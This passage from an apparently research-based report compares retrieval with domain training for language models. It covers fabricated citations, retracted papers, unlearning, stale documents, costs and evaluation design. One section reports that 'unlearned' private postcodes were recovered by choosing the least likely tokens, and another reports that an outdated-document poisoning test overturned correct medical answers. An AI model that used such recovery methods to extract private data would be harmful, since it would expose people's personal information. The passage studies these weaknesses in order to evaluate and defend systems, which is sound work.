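A model that answers from its weights has no source document to cite, so any reference it gives may not exist. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* examined references that models gave in neurocritical care, the intensive care of brain and nerve injuries. GPT invented 27% of its references and Grok 50%, many with plausible authors and page numbers.

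Retrieval reduces fabrication but does not eliminate it. Kim and colleagues asked their medical systems for references in every answer. With retrieval, 11.1% of GPT-4o's references and 34.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's matched none of the retrieved passages. The team searched for a subset of these unmatched references and could not confirm that 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's existed. If the subset was typical, about a quarter of all Llama's references and 1.5% of GPT-4o's were untraceable.

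A real reference may not support the claim it is cited for. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange forums to ten models with web search, then compared 761,495 citations with the pages they linked to. In 30.6% of citations, the answer distorted or invented what the page said. In 27.1%, the source was the wrong kind for the subject, such as a personal blog on a medical question. Models with less of one fault tended to have more of the other. GPT-5 misrepresented 42.3% of its sources and chose unsuitable ones 8.0% of the time, while Claude Haiku's rates were 12.3% and 30.1%.

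The team could not fetch the pages behind 37% of the citations, many of them on forums, and therefore calls its rates lower bounds. This is more convincing for unsuitable sources than for distorted ones, because a page that loads only in part makes an accurate citation look invented. Do and colleagues ran a similar check on Wikipedia's citations and found that most of the failures had technical causes like this. A firm that searches only its own approved documents avoids most unsuitable sources, but its model can still misrepresent suitable ones.

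*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) also describes a failure in which a model answers from memory and then attaches a passage that happens to agree. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that up to 57% of citations in RAG answers arise this way. This may not matter to an engineer checking one number, since the passage still supports it. But correcting the passage later won't correct an answer that never depended on it. A team can test for this by changing a number in a trial copy of a document and seeing whether the answer changes too.

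### Withdrawing or revising a fact

With retrieval, an administrator can delete a document and rebuild the index. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025), a plan for helping operators of a particle detector at CERN, describes the record-keeping involved. Each passage has a document identifier, a version and a timestamp. Experts set how long each document remains valid, rules mask credentials, and a log records every change to the collection.

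Removing a fact from the weights is much harder, since retraining a model without the unwanted documents usually costs too much. The cheaper alternative, machine unlearning, adjusts a finished model so that it stops producing the fact. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to memorise personal details of 400 fictitious people and then applied five unlearning methods. After one of them, the model usually answered questions about postcodes with nonsense, because the method had pushed the right letters and digits to the bottom of the probability ranking. By choosing the least likely letter or digit at each step, which anyone with the weights could do, the researchers recovered up to 97% of the postcodes.

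A model may also rebuild a deleted fact from related ones, according to *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026). *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) warns against treating a passed unlearning test as proof of deletion.

Models are also poor at recalling retractions. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 161 high-profile papers that journals had retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models classified 82% to 88% of them as not retracted.

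Tools that can search do not reliably catch retractions either. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools in mid-2025 with five questions on each of 15 retracted papers. ChatGPT 5 did best, with fully correct answers on eight papers. Three tools marketed for research got none fully right. The sample is small and the tools have changed since, but *AI misuse of retracted literature* found a similar problem in ChatGPT-4o, which based 74 of 93 answers about stem cells on retracted papers.

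Part of the problem is that similarity search doesn't account for one document replacing another. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a flaw in a software library is still unpatched. The original warning closely matches the question, but the release note announcing the fix uses different words and ranked 420th in a collection of 2,300 documents. Bacellar's remedy adds a second search for later documents about the same product, case or drug.

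| Collection | Ordinary vector search | With the second search |
|---|---|---|
| Software security advisories | 27.0% | 97.5% |
| Overruled US Supreme Court decisions | 17.2% | 92.6% |
| US drug records | 6.4% | 77.4% |

The figures are the share of questions for which the top five results were enough to establish which document was in force. These fields have case names or vulnerability numbers that link an old document to its replacement, but a folder of test reports may have nothing similar. Two versions can also be too similar for a search to tell apart. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that if a policy changes a limit from 30 days to 60, a question resembles both versions equally.

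An outdated document can overturn an answer the model would have got right. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 reversals of official guidance in medicine, law, software and platform policy. In a stress test, one outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers. Putting the date of the question in the prompt helped little. If the prompt also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 test cases, and Llama 3.1 70B in 47 to 50, depending on the format. A "valid until" field for each document is therefore probably worth maintaining, provided the system passes it to the model.

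New facts can also fail to influence a model's advice. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 methods of adding 283 cancer-treatment comparisons from 2025 onwards to five small models, including editing the weights, further training and retrieval. Most methods taught the models to say which of two treatments was better. But reversing the order of the treatments made the question harder, and no method meaningfully improved open-ended comparisons or treatment recommendations. The models had only four or eight billion weights, so stronger ones may do better.

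### Noticing an error and declining to answer

When a retrieval system gives a wrong answer, its log contains the passages it retrieved, so an engineer can work out whether the search missed the document, the model misread it, or the reasoning went wrong afterwards. There is no such record when a model answers wrongly from its weights. Neither method makes omissions easy to see. In a clinicians' review of 40 dermatology cases, Kim and colleagues found that the system missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six, whether it used no retrieval, ordinary retrieval or improved retrieval.

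Retrieval also gives a model a reason to decline a question, since it can notice that the passages don't contain the answer. In the earlier results from Do and colleagues, GPT-5 declined far more often when the search had failed. They also altered details in some questions so that no true answer existed. GPT-5 spotted 24% of these questions without retrieval and still only 50.5% with it, while GPT-4.1 spotted 1% and 2.8%.

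There is little direct evidence on whether continued pre-training changes how often a model declines to answer. In Thelwall's study, models often justified the answer "not retracted" by noting that the abstract mentioned no retraction, but the yes-or-no prompt gave them little room to answer "I don't know".

Ordinary software can add a safeguard to retrieval, such as refusing to display a strength value that appears in none of the retrieved passages. Calculated values, such as the 106 ksi that the aircraft designer gets by halving the tape's limit, would need an exception.

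### Training costs and costs per question

By a rough calculation, a firm must ask about a million questions before continued pre-training takes less computation than retrieval. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading it, so two passes over EntiGraph's 455 million synthetic tokens take as much as reading about 2.7 billion tokens. Retrieving five passages of 512 tokens adds 2,560 tokens to each question. At 1,000 questions a day, a firm would need nearly three years to ask a million, and most technical collections change sooner.

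The estimate favours training because it leaves out the supervised fine-tuning and the computation GPT-4 used to write the synthetic text. It also leaves out the search, which takes little computation by comparison. For the 10.94 billion tokens behind the materials model in *FrontierMat*, the break-even point is about 13 million questions. Repeated search lowers the break-even point, since one question may then require thousands of tokens of passages and reasoning. Speed can matter more than money, and the trained system RING began its answers much sooner than the best search pipeline.

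Keeping up with newer general models means repeating the training, which can be expensive. Lama and colleagues note that AstroSage 70B was trained on Frontier, one of the world's largest supercomputers.

### How a good average hides harm

Suppose a firm tests a model on 1,000 questions. Half ask for a fact, such as a strength limit, and half call for a derivation. Without retrieval, the model gets 40% of the factual questions and 80% of the derivations right. On factual questions, retrieval fixes 50% of the wrong answers and breaks 10% of the right ones. On derivations, it fixes 10% of the wrong answers and breaks 15% of the right ones.

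| | Factual | Derivations | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without retrieval | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Wrong answers fixed | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| Right answers broken | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Right with retrieval | 330 | 350 | 680 |
| Break-even accuracy | 83% | 40% | 75% |
| Right if only factual questions use retrieval | 330 | 400 | 730 |

Retrieval raises the overall score from 60% to 68%. Under the break-even rule, it is worth using on the whole set, because 60% is below the 75% threshold. When the rule is applied to each half separately, retrieval is worth using for the factual questions (40% is below 83%) but not for the derivations (80% is above 40%). Using retrieval for every question loses 50 correct derivations, which the overall score doesn't show. Using it only for the factual questions avoids that loss and so gives 50 more right answers.

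The sorting does not have to be perfect. If a classifier sends 10% of each half the wrong way, and those questions are typical of their half, the firm gets 712 right answers, 18 fewer than with perfect sorting. The advantage over using retrieval for everything disappears when about 28% go the wrong way. The designer's laminate question belongs to both halves because it needs strength limits and a derivation, so a system may have to choose a method for each step of a problem.

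Real results vary similarly by task. Ordinary retrieval raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at naming the diagnosis by 8.2 points on the dermatology records from Kim and colleagues, but lowered it by 0.3 points on the clinical cases from the JAMA journals.

### A test to run before deployment

Whether a firm should use retrieval, domain training or both depends on its own model and documents, so it has to measure them. The core of the test is four setups that answer the same questions:

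| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| General model | A | B |
| The same model after domain training | C | D |

Comparing A with C measures the effect of training, and comparing A with B measures the effect of retrieval. Comparing C with D shows whether the trained model can still use documents, which the chip-design model had almost stopped doing. Comparing B with D shows whether training adds anything once the documents are available. Both rows must start from the same model, or a difference between two products will look like an effect of training.

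1. Collect questions from the people who will use the system, in their own words, with answers from experts. Label each one as a factual question, a derivation or both, and include some that the collection cannot answer.
2. Add questions from documents newer than the models' training data. The pipeline of Do and colleagues wrote 1,838 such questions from recent Wikipedia articles for about $18, and 94.5% of a sample of 200 passed a human check.
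3. Run the four setups with identical prompts and settings. Run the best current general model too, with and without retrieval, because a domain-trained model may beat its own starting point and still lose to a newer one.
4. Repeat the retrieval runs with distractors in the context, including look-alike passages and outdated versions of the right document.
5. Compare the setups question by question. Calculate fix and break rates for each type of question, count wrong answers separately from refusals, and have an expert check whether a sample of citations supports the claims.

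Free-text answers need careful marking. In Lama and colleagues' astronomy test, models that got more answers right tended to score lower on BLEU, a measure of shared wording. Two judge models agreed on only 61% to 88% of marks, depending on the model they were marking. That much disagreement can hide a three-point difference, so a firm should check its judge model against human experts.

The number of questions needed to detect a difference of three points depends on how often the two setups disagree. For a paired test with the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number is approximately

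*n* = 7.85 × *d* / δ²

where δ is the difference to detect, here 0.03, and *d* is the share of questions that one setup gets right and the other gets wrong. If *d* is 20%, *n* is about 1,740. If *d* is 10%, it is about 870. Giving each setup a different set of questions would take about 4,100 per setup at 60% accuracy.

Published results suggest that *d* is realistically between about 10% and 26%. In Buskila's medical test, retrieval changed whether the answer was right on 21% to 24% of questions. In Kim and colleagues' test of 2,374 exam questions, the confidence intervals imply a *d* of about 10% for GPT-5.4 and 26% for Llama 3.1 8B. Testing a strong model therefore takes about 900 questions, and testing a small one takes about 2,300.

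These numbers apply to each type of question separately, so a firm that wants to compare the methods on both facts and derivations needs two sets of that size. Showing that retrieval helps the trained model three points less than the general one takes about twice as many questions, because the comparison combines two uncertain differences. With only 200 questions and a *d* of 20%, a team can reliably detect differences of about nine points or more. That is enough to detect the ten-point loss on derivations in the invented example, but not most of the differences between the two methods in published tests of strong models.

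Kim and colleagues advise repeating the comparison whenever the model, the retriever, the collection or the intended use changes.

### Which method suits which situation

Retrieval is the better choice for a fast-changing literature because a new paper can enter the index the day it appears. The evidence is strong for new facts. Retrieval beat plain continued pre-training by wide margins on events from 2023 and 2024, and only an elaborate training method came close on news from 2025. The evidence is weaker for revised facts, and results on outdated documents suggest that retrieval without validity dates can make answers much less reliable.

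Private records also belong in a searchable collection, not in the model's weights. A system can check who is asking before it searches a file, but a model that has memorised the file can't reliably withhold it. There is fairly strong evidence that private data can be recovered from a model after unlearning, though the tests used invented records. There is much less evidence on how accurately models answer from real private files, since most tests use public documents. An institution may also be unable to send its files to an outside company. For their work on hospital dermatology records, Kim and colleagues tested only models that their institution could run in its approved computing environment.

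For questions of settled theory, the best choice is usually a strong general model that writes out its reasoning and works without retrieved documents. Such a model has seen the principles many times in training, so irrelevant passages can hurt its answers more than useful ones can improve them. Ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's scores on both the medical exams and the clinical cases. The evidence is moderate, because the best of it comes from medicine and the physics tests used older models. Weak models are an exception, as small ones improved when they could retrieve from a collection of physics formulas.

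A small model on a local computer has the most to gain from both methods. Retrieval with a relevance filter and rewritten queries is a sensible first step. On the medical exams, the confidence interval for Llama 3.1 8B's gain runs from 4.6 to 8.6 points, which is good evidence for medicine and suggestive for other fields. Continued pre-training is worth trying next if the field has billions of tokens of text or the team can generate varied synthetic text. The evidence for combining the two is weak. EntiGraph training added little when combined with retrieval, and the chip-design model needed extra training before it could use passages again.

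A firm that uses a frontier model through a provider's interface mainly has to choose when to search. Searching makes sense for facts that are private or newer than the training data. For other questions, the model should answer without retrieved passages unless the firm's own test shows that they help. The evidence for this is moderate and mostly concerns systems that search once. Models that search repeatedly may gain much more, as they did on the linked chemistry questions, but in that test the collection contained the source of every question.
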